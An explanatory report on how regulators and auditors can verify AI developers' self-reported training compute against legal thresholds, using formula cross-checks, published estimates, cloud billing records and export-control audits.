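# Verifying self-reported training compute

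## What developers report and what it means to check it

Training compute is the total number of arithmetic operations used to train an AI model. Lawmakers in the European Union and several US states use it to decide which models need extra oversight. Developers whose models exceed a fixed number take on duties such as risk assessment and incident reporting. Erben, Negele and colleagues (2025), in *Training Compute Thresholds*, a study for the European Commission's Joint Research Centre, give the usual reasons for choosing this measure. More training compute tends to go with more capable models, developers can estimate it before training starts, and outsiders can in principle verify it. In practice, the number comes from the developer. To verify it, a regulator or auditor compares it with other evidence of the same training run, such as cloud bills, machine logs or electricity records, and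 judges whether they are consistent.

### Counting the operations

Training compute is measured in FLOPs, or floating-point operations, each of which is a single addition or multiplication of decimal numbers. Chip specifications use a similar-looking unit, FLOP per second, which measures speed. *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance*, a law journal article, compares the amount of compute to the distance a car has travelled. In that analogy, a chip's rating is the car's speed. Policy writers sometimes confuse the two units. For instance, CSIS's *Toward a Federal Framework* defines FLOPs as operations "per second" while describing legal thresholds set in total operations.

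In its July 2025 guidelines on general-purpose AI models, the European Commission (2025) offers developers two ways to count. One starts from the hardware:

C = N × L × H × U

Here C is the training compute, N the number of chips, L the time they ran in seconds, and H the peak speed of one chip in FLOP per second. U is the utilization, the share of peak speed that the chips reach on the training arithmetic. Chips spend much of their time waiting for data from memory or for results from other chips, so utilization is well below 100%. The Commission assumes 50% in its worked examples.

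Take an invented case, the example run. A developer trains a language model on 4,096 Nvidia H100 chips for 75 days, which is 6.48 million seconds, or 7.37 million chip-hours (a chip-hour is one chip in use for one hour). The Commission puts the H100's peak at 989 trillion FLOP per second. At 35% utilization:

4,096 × (6.48×10^6) × (9.89×10^14) × 0.35 ≈ 9.2×10^24 FLOP

The invented developer reports that figure. A checker can count the chips, date the run and look up the chips' peak speed. The last step needs some care because peak speed depends on the number format, while the Commission counts every operation equally whatever the format. Utilization is much harder to observe from outside. Without it, the formula gives only a capacity ceiling of 2.6×10^25 FLOP, the most those chips could have done in 75 days at full speed. The example run passes the EU's threshold of 10^25 at just over 38%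 utilization, about three percentage points above what the developer claimed. It comes to 1.05×10^25 at 40% and 1.3×10^25 at the Commission's illustrative 50%.

The other method ignores the chips and starts from the model:

C ≈ 6 × P × D

P is the number of parameters, the adjustable values inside the model, and D is the number of training tokens, the words and word fragments that the model reads. The 6 is the approximate number of operations per parameter for each token. The forward pass through the model uses each parameter in about one multiplication and one addition. The backward pass, in which the software works out how to adjust the parameters, takes about twice as many operations, which brings the total to six. If the example run trained a model of 100 billion parameters on 15.3 trillion tokens, the count is 6 × 10^11 × 1.53×10^13, again about 9.2×10^24 FLOP.

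The shortcut holds for dense transformers, the standard language-model design in which every token passes through every parameter. In a mixture-of-experts model, each token uses only some of the parameters, so multiplying by all of them would overstate the total. D counts a token every time the model reads it. In one of the Commission's examples, a model went through 61 billion tokens 164 times, for about 10 trillion training tokens. A checker who knew only the size of that dataset and used it as D would underestimate the training compute by a factor of 164.

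The two formulas share no inputs, so agreement between them is evidence for the declared figure, provided the developer did not derive one formula's inputs from the other's result. Erben and colleagues list this kind of comparison, a concordance check, among the possible ways to verify a declared figure. A developer can, however, calculate utilization by dividing the second count by the capacity ceiling. If the example run's 35% was calculated this way, the two results match by construction. A checker therefore has to ask how the developer measured utilization before relying on the match.

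### What belongs in the total

Both formulas depend on knowing which operations to count, but *The Role of Compute Thresholds for AI Governance* found no agreed standard for this. Published estimates usually cover the final pre-training run, in which a model learns from a large body of general data, but not test runs or later fine-tuning.

EU law counts compute more broadly. The AI Act's threshold applies to cumulative compute, which the Commission interprets as all compute that contributed to the model's capabilities, including fine-tuning and the generation of private synthetic data (training text that another model wrote). Discarded data counts too, so a developer who generates 100 samples and keeps the best ten must count the compute for all 100. Developers may leave out safety evaluations, failed experiments, and the compute used to train a "parent" model whose outputs then taught the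 new one (distillation).

In *Practical Principles for AI Cost and Compute Accounting*, Casper, Bailey and Schreier (2025) argue for counting the parent model, because a narrow boundary encourages developers to move work into whatever stage the rules exempt. They cite DeepSeek-V3, whose reported direct cost of under $6 million excluded the stronger model used to help train it. But a wide boundary requires developers to trace costs back through models they may not have trained. Casper and colleagues partly address this by exempting open resources that developers get free from others.

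The choice of which compute to count can determine whether a model crosses a regulatory threshold. The example run is about 8×10^23 FLOP below the EU threshold. If fine-tuning or generating private synthetic data used another 9% of the main run's compute, including it would put the model over the threshold, even if the original count was correct.

### Who must report, and above what number

| Law or proposal | Line, in FLOP | State in early December 2026 |
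|---|---|---|
| EU AI Act | 10^25 | In force; fines possible since 2 August 2026 |
| California SB 53 | 10^26 | Enacted |
| New York RAISE Act | 10^26 | Enacted |
| FRONTIER Act (US House) | 10^26 as introduced | Pending; its co-sponsor has issued a revised version |
| Anthropic's draft federal bill | 10^25 | Leaked draft; not among the main bills before Congress |

Only the EU's AI Act requires a full compute notice. Under the Act, a model trained with more than 10^25 FLOP is presumed to have "high-impact capabilities", which puts it in the class of general-purpose models with systemic risk. The provider (the company that places the model on the market) must notify the Commission within two weeks of crossing that threshold or learning that the model will cross it. Since companies set chips aside well before a large run, the Commission expects them to estimate the total before pre-training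 begins. The notice must give the compute to two significant figures and describe how the provider estimated it. The provider may argue that its model poses no systemic risk despite exceeding the threshold, but it has to show this.

The EU amended the Act in 2026 and postponed its rules for certain high-risk systems, but the rules for general-purpose models stayed on schedule. Xinhua's *EU to expand enforcement of AI Act from August 2* (2026) reported the Commission's announcement that its AI Office would start enforcing these rules on August 2. Fines can reach 3% of a company's worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher. Providers of models that were on the market before August 2025 have until August 2027 to comply.

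A provider whose estimate falls below the threshold doesn't have to send the Commission a systemic-risk notice, but it must keep monitoring its compute use. The developer of the example run, at 9.2×10^24 FLOP, would still have documentation and copyright obligations, because the Commission treats most language models above 10^23 FLOP as general-purpose models. To check the developer's figure, the Commission would have to require the developer to provide it, under powers it has held since August 2026.

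The 10^26 threshold in the United States dates to President Biden's October 2023 executive order, which President Trump later revoked. California's SB 53 applies to anyone who has trained, or started to train, a model with more than 10^26 integer or floating-point operations, counting later fine-tuning and reinforcement learning as well as the original run. The Future of Privacy Forum's *Frontier AI Goes Federal* reports the same threshold in New York's RAISE Act. According to CSIS, RAISE gives developers above the threshold 72 hours to report a safety incident. Illinois has since passed a similar law, SB 315.

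No federal statute sets a compute threshold yet. The FRONTIER Act, which Representatives Jay Obernolte and Lori Trahan introduced in July 2026, would set one at 10^26, and Rep. Trahan's office's *Section-by-Section Summary* (2026) includes any later "substantial modification" in the count. A draft bill that Anthropic, the company behind the Claude models, circulated to lawmakers would set a lower threshold of 10^25, according to 24/7 Wall St.'s *Anthropic's AI Safety Bill Reaches Beyond Big Tech, Sacks Warns* (2026). David Sacks, a former AI adviser to the Trump administration, objected that this would burden small companies, since the leading models now take around 10^27 FLOP, as EconoTimes' *David Sacks Warns Proposed 10²⁵-FLOPs AI Threshold Could Raise Costs* reported. Hashim (2026), in *Anthropic's weak AI bill undermines its 'safety first' approach*, noted that the draft would override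 the three state laws, and that Anthropic had promised to revise the language that does so. The draft is far from becoming law, and Hashim, Irwin and Ford (2026), in *The strongest AI bills yet*, did not include it among the three serious frontier AI bills they counted on 4 December.

All of these thresholds depend on the developer's own count. In Europe the provider picks the method, makes the estimate and decides whether the result requires a notice. In California a developer determines for itself whether the law applies to it. *Trust but Verify* (Singer, Bateman and colleagues, 2026), a Carnegie Endowment report on California's SB 53, describes the law as trusting companies to design and disclose their safety practices while empowering government bodies to verify the claims. Those claims concern risks and safeguards, whereas the compute figure determines which companies have to make them.

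### The 30% margin

The Commission accepts an estimate of training compute made by any method if, in the provider's "best judgement", it is accurate to within 30% of the reported figure. The provider must also document its assumptions and uncertainties. The Commission allows estimates because exact totals are hard to get, especially before training has finished.

For the example run, a 30% margin either way on 9.2×10^24 FLOP gives a range from 6.4×10^24 to 1.2×10^25, which includes the EU line. That range corresponds to chip utilization between about 25% and 45%. The invented developer could therefore report 9.2×10^24 in good faith, meet the Commission's standard of accuracy, and still have trained a model that belongs above the line. The same ambiguity affects every reported figure from about 7.7×10^24 to 1.4×10^25.

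The Commission bases the provider's next step on the estimated value, so a figure just under the line leads to monitoring but no notice. That works for a company filling in a form, but a checker needs more precise evidence. To show that the example run stayed below 10^25, an auditor would have to rule out an undercount of 9%, which is impossible with evidence accurate only to within 30%. Had the developer reported 3×10^24, the same evidence would be enough, since the true total would have to be more than three times the reported one to change the outcome. Auditors use the term materiality for the size of error that would change a user's decision. Here it depends almost entirely on how far the reported figure is from a threshold. At 10^27, where Sacks places the leading models, a precise count isn't needed to tell which side of the EU line a model is on.

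### An under-reported run and an undeclared run

A developer's report is accurate if what it states, such as the size of a training run, is correct, and complete if it leaves nothing out. An incomplete report may omit a stage of a declared model's training, such as a compute-intensive round of fine-tuning, or, at the extreme, an entire training run. Erben and colleagues treat verifying declared amounts and searching for undeclared runs as separate problems.

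A declared run has dates, a set of chips, a model and a dataset, and the checker can ask the developer for records of each. The chips and dates also set an upper limit on the run's compute. If the example run really used 4,096 chips for 75 days, it cannot have used more than the capacity ceiling of 2.6×10^25 FLOP, so the reported figure is too low by a factor of 2.9 at most.

For an undeclared run there is no such limit and no list of records to request. Suppose an auditor confirms every detail of the example run. The same 4,096 chips had another 290 days in the year, enough for three more runs of equal size, and the audit does not cover those days. To rule out a second run, the auditor would need to know what the chips were doing on all the other days, and would need the same information about any chips the company rented, borrowed from a partner or kept in another country. If the auditor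 missed even one cluster, a second run would remain possible. The regulator may not know which companies to look at, because a developer that has never crossed a threshold, or never admitted to it, has filed nothing.

Larger training runs are somewhat easier to detect. At 35% utilization, a run of 10^26 FLOP takes about 80 million H100 chip-hours, or about 37,000 chips working for three months. Few companies have that many, and chip makers, cloud providers and power suppliers would all have some trace of them. A run of 10^25 FLOP needs a tenth as much, about 3,700 chips over the same period, so a lower legal threshold makes an undeclared run easier to hide.

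Besides concordance checks, Erben and colleagues list whistleblower protection and monitoring of large computing clusters as possible verification methods. A concordance check needs two estimates of the same run, so it works only for runs already known to exist. A whistleblower, or cluster activity that does not match the owner's account, can reveal an unreported run.

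## Published compute figures beside independent estimates

A concordance check needs a figure from the developer and enough information for someone else to estimate it independently. For the leading AI models of late 2026, outsiders usually have neither. In December, *AI leaders say they want transparency* (Bachler, Ritchie and Ortiz-Ospina, 2026), an article on the data site Our World in Data, called on AI companies to publish the training compute of their models. The article charts notable models since 1950, and only a minority of the figures come from the developers. The rest are estimates by the research group Epoch AI, and they can be off by a factor of 30 or more.

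In her newsletter summary, *AI leaders say they want to be transparent*, Ritchie (2026) added that half the models are missing from the chart because researchers could not produce any estimate. No figure on her timeline of the leading models comes directly from a company, and almost every model from the past year lacks even a rough estimate. She points out that the companies do have the numbers, because they need them for regulatory reporting.

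### What developers of open models disclose

Developers who let anyone download their models publish more about training than those who don't, but they seldom give a complete account of the compute. In *What Carries Forward*, Ul Islam and Zaman (2026) scored the documentation of 41 releases from 17 open model families on 24 yes-or-no criteria about pre-training. The criteria come from the 2025 Foundation Model Transparency Index, a scorecard of what AI developers disclose. ChatGPT extracted the evidence and proposed scores, and both authors checked every score. Only two of the 41 releases met the criterion for training compute, which requires the total and a description of how the developer measured or estimated it.

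That criterion is strict. Meta reported a figure of 3.8×10^25 FLOP for Llama 3.1, but the model failed because Meta did not explain how it arrived at the number. A developer can therefore fail and still have published useful information. The sample also leans toward well-documented models, since nearly every entry needed a technical report to qualify.

Judging by the other scores, most open models are released without the hardware figures an outsider needs for a concordance check. Thirty-seven releases disclosed the size of their training data, which together with the parameter count often allows a rough calculation of compute from the model's side. Nineteen disclosed the number and type of chips, but only two gave both the length of the run and the chip-hours.

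Disclosure did not reliably improve with time. Ul Islam and Zaman compared 24 pairs of consecutive releases from the same model family, and the total score fell in 11 and rose in six. On the four compute criteria, they counted ten losses and six gains. OLMo 3, for example, gained credit for disclosing its hardware but lost the credit OLMo 2 had earned for total compute.

AI companies' public statements often give a number without the method behind it. In *From Claim to Check*, a paper at the 2026 ICML machine learning conference, Chaudhury checked whether a reader could validate 61 claims from 16 public documents by 12 model developers, using only the information released with each claim. The paper scored the claims on six fields and found 21% of them, about 13, directly verifiable. The rest failed mostly because of ambiguous wording, incomplete descriptions of the test procedure, or missing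 access to what the developer had used. These claims concerned performance, safety and reliability, so the 21% is not a success rate for compute figures, but Llama 3.1's compute figure has the same kind of gap.

### How Epoch AI makes its estimates

Epoch AI's *Estimation*, the guide to the group's database, explains how its researchers estimate training compute when a developer publishes no total. If they know enough about the model and its data, they count operations, as in the 6 × P × D formula. Otherwise they work from the hardware and usually have to assume a utilization rate, typically 30 to 50% for large runs. If they have neither kind of detail, they may infer compute from benchmark scores.

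One of the guide's examples is ImageGPT, a 2020 model from OpenAI. OpenAI had disclosed about 2,500 chip-days on Nvidia's V100 chip but neither the number format nor the utilization. Epoch AI's researchers assumed 16-bit arithmetic, which gives a peak of 125 trillion FLOP per second, and 30% utilization:

2,500 × 86,400 × (1.25×10^14) × 0.3 ≈ 8.1×10^21 FLOP

They label each estimate by how much they had to assume, and each label stands for a 90% confidence interval:

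| Label | Range | Typical basis |
|---|---|---|
| Confident | within 3× | Reported details, perhaps with an assumed utilization |
| Likely | within 10× | Further ambiguity, such as an unknown number format |
| Speculative | within 31× | Credible guesses about chips and training time |

The factor of 30 that Bachler cites matches Epoch AI's Speculative label, which applies to its GPT-4 estimate because that estimate relied on secondhand reports. Such an estimate is of little use for applying a legal threshold, since its range crosses the EU's 10^25 line unless the central figure is below about 3×10^23 or above 3×10^26. Even a Confident estimate of 9.2×10^24 for the example run would cross the line, with a range from 3.1×10^24 to 2.8×10^25.

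Careful counts can also differ because they cover different work. Epoch AI includes pre-training and post-training but not synthetic data generation, which the EU also counts. For Microsoft's phi-4, generating synthetic data took about 25% of the pre-training compute budget, an unusually large share. Post-training can add a similar amount. When DeepSeek turned a base model into the reasoning model R1-Zero, the reinforcement learning used about a fifth as much compute as the base model's pre-training, so an estimate for the base model alone would be well below the total for R1-Zero.

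### The concordance check

Erben and colleagues propose that the provider submit both the hardware-based and the parameter-based figure, so that the regulator can also compare them with the provider's other disclosures. The regulator could derive a third figure of its own, for instance by estimating chip-hours from the electricity used in training. Each additional method makes under-reporting harder, because a false total has to fit more evidence.

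Some disagreement between the two methods is normal. In earlier research that Erben and colleagues cite, they differed by at most a factor of 2, even when the researchers had to guess some inputs. Erben and colleagues consider a gap above a factor of 10 implausible and therefore evidence of non-compliance. They set no rule for gaps between 2 and 10, but a regulator who wants more certainty can ask the provider to justify each estimate and hand over the numbers behind it.

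The Commission's 30% margin implies a tighter limit. If the true total can be up to 30% below or above the reported figure, an acceptable report can be between 0.77 and 1.43 times the true total. Two acceptable estimates of the same run can therefore differ by at most a factor of about 1.9. If two estimates differ by more, at least one fails the Commission's standard, but you can't tell from the comparison which one.

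### Two documented models

Meta released Llama 3.1 405B in July 2024. It has 405 billion parameters and read about 15.6 trillion tokens, so the short formula gives:

6 × (4.05×10^11) × (1.56×10^13) ≈ 3.8×10^25 FLOP

This estimate matches the figure in Meta's report. Erben and colleagues compared it with a fuller calculation that accounts for the small share of very long texts in the training data, which take more operations per token. The fuller calculation gave 4.06×10^25 operations, about 6% more.

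Meta's model card lists 30.84 million H100 hours. At full speed, those hours would yield 1.1×10^26 FLOP, so the reported total implies 35% utilization, which is in the normal range. That percentage is calculated from the two reported figures, so it can't confirm either, but Meta's technical report separately gives 38 to 43% for its main training configurations. At those rates, the chip-hours would yield 4.2×10^25 to 4.7×10^25 FLOP, which is 10 to 24% above the reported total. This gap is unsurprising because chips spend some of their hours on restarts and other interruptions. The reported total and this range are far above the EU threshold and well below 10^26 FLOP, which the run could have reached only at about 91% utilization.

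DeepSeek-V3, which the Chinese company DeepSeek released in December 2024, is a harder case. DeepSeek trained it on 2,048 H800 chips, a version of the H100 that Nvidia made for the Chinese market with slower links between chips. The company reported 2.788 million chip-hours, or about 57 days on the whole cluster. The model is a mixture of experts that uses about 37 billion of its 671 billion parameters for each token, and it read 14.8 trillion tokens:

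6 × (3.7×10^10) × (1.48×10^13) ≈ 3.3×10^24 FLOP

An outsider who multiplied by all 671 billion parameters would get 6.0×10^25 operations, about 18 times too many. A regulator applying the factor-of-10 rule would then suspect the developer, although the error was the outsider's. The chip-hours rule out the higher estimate, because those chips could not have done that many operations even at full speed.

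The number of operations DeepSeek's H800s could have done depends on the number format. An H800 performs about twice as many operations per second on 8-bit numbers as on 16-bit ones, and DeepSeek did much of its training in 8-bit arithmetic.

| | Llama 3.1 405B | DeepSeek-V3 |
|---|---|---|
| Chip-hours | 30.84 million (H100) | 2.788 million (H800) |
| Parameter-based count, in FLOP | 3.8×10^25 | 3.3×10^24 |
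| Capacity ceiling at 16-bit speed | 1.1×10^26 | 9.9×10^24 |
| Implied utilization | 35% | 33% |
| Capacity ceiling at 8-bit speed | – | 2.0×10^25 |
| Implied utilization | – | 17% |

A checker using the 16-bit speed would conclude that DeepSeek's chips could not have reached the EU threshold, but the 8-bit speed gives a maximum of twice the threshold. Erben and colleagues recommend using the 8-bit speed when a chip's records can't separate work in different formats, and accept that this may overstate the total. For DeepSeek-V3, the 8-bit speed and an assumed 35% utilization give 7.0×10^24 FLOP, or 2.1 times the parameter-based count. That is slightly more than the factor of 2, although nothing in the figures suggests dishonesty.

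The public argument over DeepSeek-V3 in early 2025 was about money and chips. DeepSeek estimated the cost at about $5.6 million, assuming $2 per chip-hour, and stated that this excluded earlier research and test runs. Critics replied that the company had access to many more chips than the 2,048 it reported using for this run and had spent far more overall. Both claims could be true without changing the count of operations, because chips used on other projects added nothing to this run. To dispute the figure of 3.3×10^24 operations, a critic would have to show that the model was larger, trained on more tokens or trained for longer than DeepSeek reported.

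### The 2026 disagreement over frontier models

For the newest models, the public has only general statements. On 4 December 2026, Anthropic co-founder Sam McCandlish said that outsiders had overestimated the compute used to train its Claude models. He said that most of the Claude models released in 2026 took less than 10^26 FLOP, and some considerably less, according to *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026), a report by the Chinese technology news site IT之家. These included models that had advanced the frontier. He acknowledged that disclosing this put Anthropic at a competitive disadvantage, but thought the issue had become too important for secrecy.

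The 10^27 FLOP attributed to David Sacks is about ten times higher, but its origin is unclear. EconoTimes credits him with the number only in a subheading, and the body of the article repeats it as background without a source. 24/7 Wall St. quoted an October post in which Sacks asked whether 10^25 was "still the frontier".

Under the JRC study's rule, a tenfold difference between two estimates of the same model would look like evidence of non-compliance, but McCandlish was talking about most of Anthropic's releases and Sacks about leading models in general. Both statements could be true if the largest models, from Anthropic or its rivals, took far more compute than the typical Claude release. McCandlish said that Anthropic could not see other developers' data but believed that it trained more efficiently than they did. Each man's number also suits his side of the dispute over a 10^25 threshold,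 which Anthropic supports and Sacks opposes.

Outside estimators have had to adjust. backslashN (2026), in *backslashN's Shortform*, a thread on the forum LessWrong, noted that McCandlish's count includes post-training. Another user, Vladimir Nesov, replied that the statement left room for Anthropic's largest models, Mythos and Fable, to exceed 10^26. He had previously put the initial training of the Opus 4 models at 3×10^26, and he now considered what would have to change if the true figure were a quarter of that. His earlier guess corresponds to about 650 billion active parameters and 120 training tokens for each one. He cut these to about 450 billion and 60:

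6 × (4.5×10^11) × (60 × 4.5×10^11) ≈ 7.3×10^25 FLOP

Both sets of guesses describe a plausible model. Nesov chose the new set because it fits what McCandlish had said, so its agreement with Anthropic's statement is not evidence that the statement is true.

*Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* (Kaplan, 2026) released Anthropic's record of pretraining loss, which measures how well a model predicts text before any reinforcement learning. OpenAI had released its own record in November. A checker can't convert a loss figure directly into FLOP, because better algorithms can lower the loss without extra compute. Anthropic's *Measurements for understanding the pace of AI development inside frontier labs* covers how the company allocates its compute. Anthropic also plans to let independent evaluators see internal data comparable to what its own risk teams see, which might eventually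 allow someone outside the company to check McCandlish's statement.

### What a discrepancy says about honesty

When a reported figure and an estimate disagree, the cause is often a wrong assumption about number format, active parameters or utilization, or that the two totals include different stages. An honest developer can usually explain the gap by sharing its inputs. If a developer refuses, or its inputs don't produce the reported total, a regulator has much better grounds for suspicion than the gap alone provides.

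The factor of 10 is also a very loose test for a single run whose chip-hours are known. The example run's capacity ceiling is only 2.9 times its reported figure, so a hardware estimate based on its true chip-hours could not be ten times higher. A gap above 10 more likely comes from false chip-hours, a wrong parameter count or a training stage missing from one of the totals.

Agreement between the two methods is weak evidence of honesty when the developer supplies all the inputs. Suppose the example run had really used 1.4×10^25 FLOP, with 23.3 trillion tokens and 53% utilization. The developer could report 15.3 trillion tokens and 35% instead, and both formulas would again give 9.2×10^24. Erben and colleagues accept that the check can't detect such fraud, because direct verification would require the regulator or a trusted third party to have access to the hardware. Comparing figures from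 several companies helps somewhat, but doesn't give complete assurance. The developer would still have to make its job logs and data records fit the false numbers, and it could not alter records that a cloud provider keeps.

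## Cloud bills and statements from compute providers

When a developer rents chips, the cloud provider records which machines the developer had and for how long, because it charges for that time. *Governing Through the Cloud* (Heim, Fist and colleagues, 2024) argued that regulators should use these records to check what AI developers report. It compared cloud providers to banks, which verify their customers' identities and keep transaction records that the authorities can ask for. The paper assumed the legal framework of President Biden's executive order, which has since been revoked, but more recent proposals still start from the paper's account of what providers can measure.

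### What a provider records

Heim and colleagues interviewed providers and read their privacy policies to find out what data the providers collect and how easily a customer could falsify it.

| Record | Examples | Do providers collect it? | Could a customer falsify it? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Customer details | Name, billing address, payment card, internet addresses | Yes | Much of it |
| Billing data | Type of hardware, hours of use | Yes | Very hard or impossible |
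| Cluster measurements | Power draw, traffic between machines | Yes | Partly, by changing how the software runs, probably at a cost in speed |
| Machine measurements | Chip utilization, memory traffic | Some do | Partly, at a similar cost |
| The work itself | Code, training data | No | – |

To bill a customer, the provider needs to know the chip type, the number of machines, and when the customer started and stopped using them. Some customers pay for machines on demand, by the second or the hour, while others reserve them for days or months and pay whether or not they use them. The provider also meters the data entering and leaving the cluster and knows how the machines are wired together, which matters because chips can share a training run only if they can exchange data quickly. No major provider publishes exactly how it allocates, measures and invoices usage, so an auditor would need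 both the records and an explanation of them.

The auditor should ask for itemized records, because little can be inferred about compute from a total in dollars. At $2 per chip-hour, the rate DeepSeek assumed, the example run would cost about $14.7 million. An auditor who saw only that sum, and thought the price could be from $1.50 to $3, would estimate between 4.9 and 9.8 million chip-hours.

### What the bill settles for the example run

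Suppose the hypothetical developer rented all its chips from one provider. The bill lists 4,096 H100s for 1,800 hours, which confirms the chip-hours and therefore the capacity ceiling of 2.6×10^25 FLOP. Heim and colleagues call an estimate from billing data a theoretical compute budget, and one that uses measurements such as chip utilization an empirical compute budget. Both are upper limits on the compute used in a training run, since some of the operations may not have been for training.

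For many customers, an upper limit on compute is enough. Reaching the EU's 10^25 threshold takes at least about 2.8 million H100-hours, and reaching the 10^26 threshold in California and New York takes at least 28 million. If the customer might have used 8-bit arithmetic, which doubles the chip's peak speed, the auditor should halve both numbers. Even then, the bill alone is enough to show that the example run stayed below the California and New York threshold. It can't rule out that the run crossed the EU threshold, because the developer bought more than twice the chip-hours needed to reach 10^25 at full speed.

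To tell whether the run crossed the EU threshold, the auditor has to know how efficiently the chips ran, which the bill doesn't record. The bill also doesn't record what the chips were used for. The same 7.37 million chip-hours would appear if the customer had trained several smaller models or used the chips to answer users' questions. If the customer had reserved the chips, the total might also include a week when they were idle. The provider could narrow these possibilities with its cluster and machine measurements, if it collected them at the time and kept them.

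### The compute provisioning audit

Avellar and Grunewald (2026) turned the idea into a procedure for US export controls in *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports*. The Commerce Department's Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) enforces these controls. Suppose BIS let a foreign cloud company buy American chips on condition that it sold no more than a set amount of compute to certain customers. A compute provisioning audit would check whether the company had stayed within the limit.

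The cloud provider compiles its billing or usage records for the period and its allocation logs, which list the machines it assigned to each account. It links these records to each customer's identifier and adds measurements of utilization or power draw where it has them. It then calculates each customer's total compute with the Commission's hardware formula (peak speed × utilization × active seconds × number of chips).

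If the provider has no measured utilization, it can multiply the billed chip-hours by a default utilization rate or infer the total from power use. Avellar and Grunewald don't say what the default should be. For the example run, a default of 30% gives 7.9×10^24 FLOP, which is below the EU threshold, but the Commission's 50% would put the run above it.

Next, the provider adds up all of a customer's jobs and compares the total with the hours billed. If the example developer's jobs came to 6.9 million chip-hours, the provider would have to explain the other 470,000. The chips may have been idle during those hours, or, at 35% utilization, they could have done about 6×10^23 FLOP of work missing from the job records.

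Twice a year, the provider would send BIS or an accredited auditor a report of each customer's total FLOP, along with the supporting billing and utilization records. No system for accrediting these auditors exists yet. Avellar and Grunewald favor creating one because BIS has a small budget and outdated technology.

An export regulator wants to know how much compute a customer received, while an AI regulator wants to know how much went into one model. If the example developer kept its 4,096 chips for six months at 35% utilization, the report would show about 2.2×10^25 FLOP. That is over the EU threshold, although the example run used less than half of it. A half-yearly report could also arrive months after the EU's two-week deadline for notices, so it would be more useful for checking old notices than for prompting new ones.

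The cloud provider does all four steps itself. The reviewer sees what the provider chose to compile, so the "audit" is closer to a report with supporting documents. Avellar and Grunewald acknowledge that most of their methods rely to some degree on documents that a company could falsify. They rate this method "medium" for effectiveness, meaning a sophisticated actor could find a way around it. The rating is their own judgment, since nobody uses such audits to enforce export controls yet.

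### How independent is the provider?

An auditor can also skip the full procedure and ask the provider for a signed statement about one customer, much as financial auditors ask a bank to confirm a client's balance. For the example run, the statement would give the account holder, the chip type and count, the dates, the locations and the network linking the machines. It should also state whether the provider measured utilization and whether the customer rented anything else that year. The auditor should get the statement directly from the provider, since one that comes through the developer is easier to forge.

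Heim and colleagues suggest that the provider could compare its records with a declaration from the customer. For example, a developer might declare that it trained several small models instead of one large one. The provider would check whether the usage fits the declaration, ask for an explanation if it doesn't, and refer unresolved cases to the regulator. The developer would not have to show its code to anyone.

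Bills and statements from a compute provider are most useful when the provider has no stake in the answer. Google is both provider and developer, because it trains its Gemini models in its own data centers. There is no outside customer to bill, and a statement from Google's cloud division would be the developer vouching for itself. Heim and colleagues argue that a company shouldn't escape the rules by classing its usage as internal, and their scheme covers companies such as Meta that supply most of their own computing power. Those companies would have to keep records, but the records wouldn't be independent. An auditor would have to test them against outside evidence, such as chip purchases or electricity use.

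Other providers are separate companies that have invested in the developer. Microsoft has invested in OpenAI, and Amazon and Google have both invested in Anthropic while also selling it computing power. Such a provider gains if its customer avoids regulation, and it may not want to upset one of its largest buyers. Its statement still has some value as evidence of chip-hours, because to understate them the provider would have to contradict its own invoices and the revenue it reports to shareholders. But the customer pays the same whether the chips run at 35% or 53% utilization, so a friendly provider could misstate utilization without changing an invoice. An auditor can therefore trust a related provider's chip-hours more than its utilization figure.

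The opposite problem arises in the case Avellar and Grunewald had in mind, where the cloud company faces penalties for selling too much compute. This gives it a reason to underreport its sales, even if it has no tie to the customer.

A reseller rents machines from a data center operator and rents them out again. The operator can confirm how many chips it supplied but may know only the reseller as its customer. The reseller can name the developer but may have no access to the hardware. The auditor would therefore need a statement from each. If the two statements agree on the machines and dates, together they are better evidence than either alone.

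### Several providers, several names

A developer can rent from more than one provider, often for ordinary reasons such as price or a shortage of chips. If the example run had used three providers in turn for 25 days each, each provider would have billed 2.46 million chip-hours. At 16-bit speed, that is at most 8.7×10^24 FLOP, which is under the EU threshold, so no single provider would have had grounds to think that its customer might cross it.

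To catch developers who move a training run between providers to stay under a 10^25 FLOP threshold, Heim and colleagues recommend that providers estimate a customer's speed as well as its total compute. At full speed, 4,096 H100s would reach the threshold in 29 days. A provider that saw a customer working at that rate for 25 days could flag the account even though the total was still below the threshold. This wouldn't help if the developer also divided the chips among providers, because each provider would then see a lower speed. Avellar and Grunewald propose that cloud providers share information about their customers, as banks do to detect fraud that spans several institutions.

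Auditing a single declared run is easier because the developer can list its providers and authorize each one to reply to the auditor. Their statements add up to the run's total chip-hours if the list is complete. If it isn't, the developer's accounts might still show payments to an unlisted cloud company.

Adding up usage also requires knowing which accounts belong to the same company. If two subsidiaries of the example developer had each rented 2,048 chips from one provider, a report with one line per account would show two customers at about 4.6×10^24 FLOP each. Customer details are also the easiest part of the record for a customer to fake. Heim and colleagues point to banks' stricter checks on high-risk clients, which can include commissioning an investigation into who ultimately owns the company. Such checks are expensive, but very few customers rent enough chips to train a frontier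 model.

In early 2024 the Commerce Department proposed rules that would have made US cloud providers and their foreign resellers verify the identity of all foreign customers. Providers would have had to report when a foreign customer trained a very large model. Critics said that checking every foreign customer would do little against cyberattacks while harming privacy and making US providers less competitive. The proposal, which partly implemented the Biden order, didn't cover American customers. Heim and colleagues wanted to include them above a high threshold.

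Some identity checks now come through export licenses instead. In January 2026, BIS's *Revision to License Review Policy for Advanced Computing Commodities* (2026) replaced a presumption of denial with case-by-case review for exports of certain chips to China and Macau. Applicants must list any intended cloud users that are based in China or several other countries, or that have a parent company there.

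For higher-risk customers, Avellar and Grunewald would have exporters collect details of ownership, directors, intended use and the location of the computers, then check the names against commercial databases that trace corporate links. Independent auditors would check that the exporters had done this. The scheme is weak because it relies on exporters to notice and admit that a customer is large enough to need the check. An exporter could avoid scrutiny by not reporting the customer, so they suggest comparing its filings with export licenses and shipping records.

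### What the law requires of cloud providers

Until recently, US export law placed few limits on rented computing power. According to *BIS Issues Interim Final Rule on Remote Access to Supercomputing Capabilities*, a client alert by the law firm Wiley, the Bureau of Industry and Security (BIS) concluded in 2009 and repeated in 2014 that its regulations did not cover providing computing capacity through the cloud. A Chinese company that could not import a chip could therefore rent the same chip in another country.

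That changed on 19 November 2026, when BIS's *Addressing Remote Access to Advanced Semiconductors* (2026) took effect. Exporters now need a license to ship advanced chips to any data center they know will provide a "significant" volume of computing power to companies with headquarters or an ultimate parent in Macau, China or another country under a US arms embargo. Data centers that already serve such companies have 90 days to obtain a license to continue. Commercial recommender systems, such as those online shops use, are exempt.

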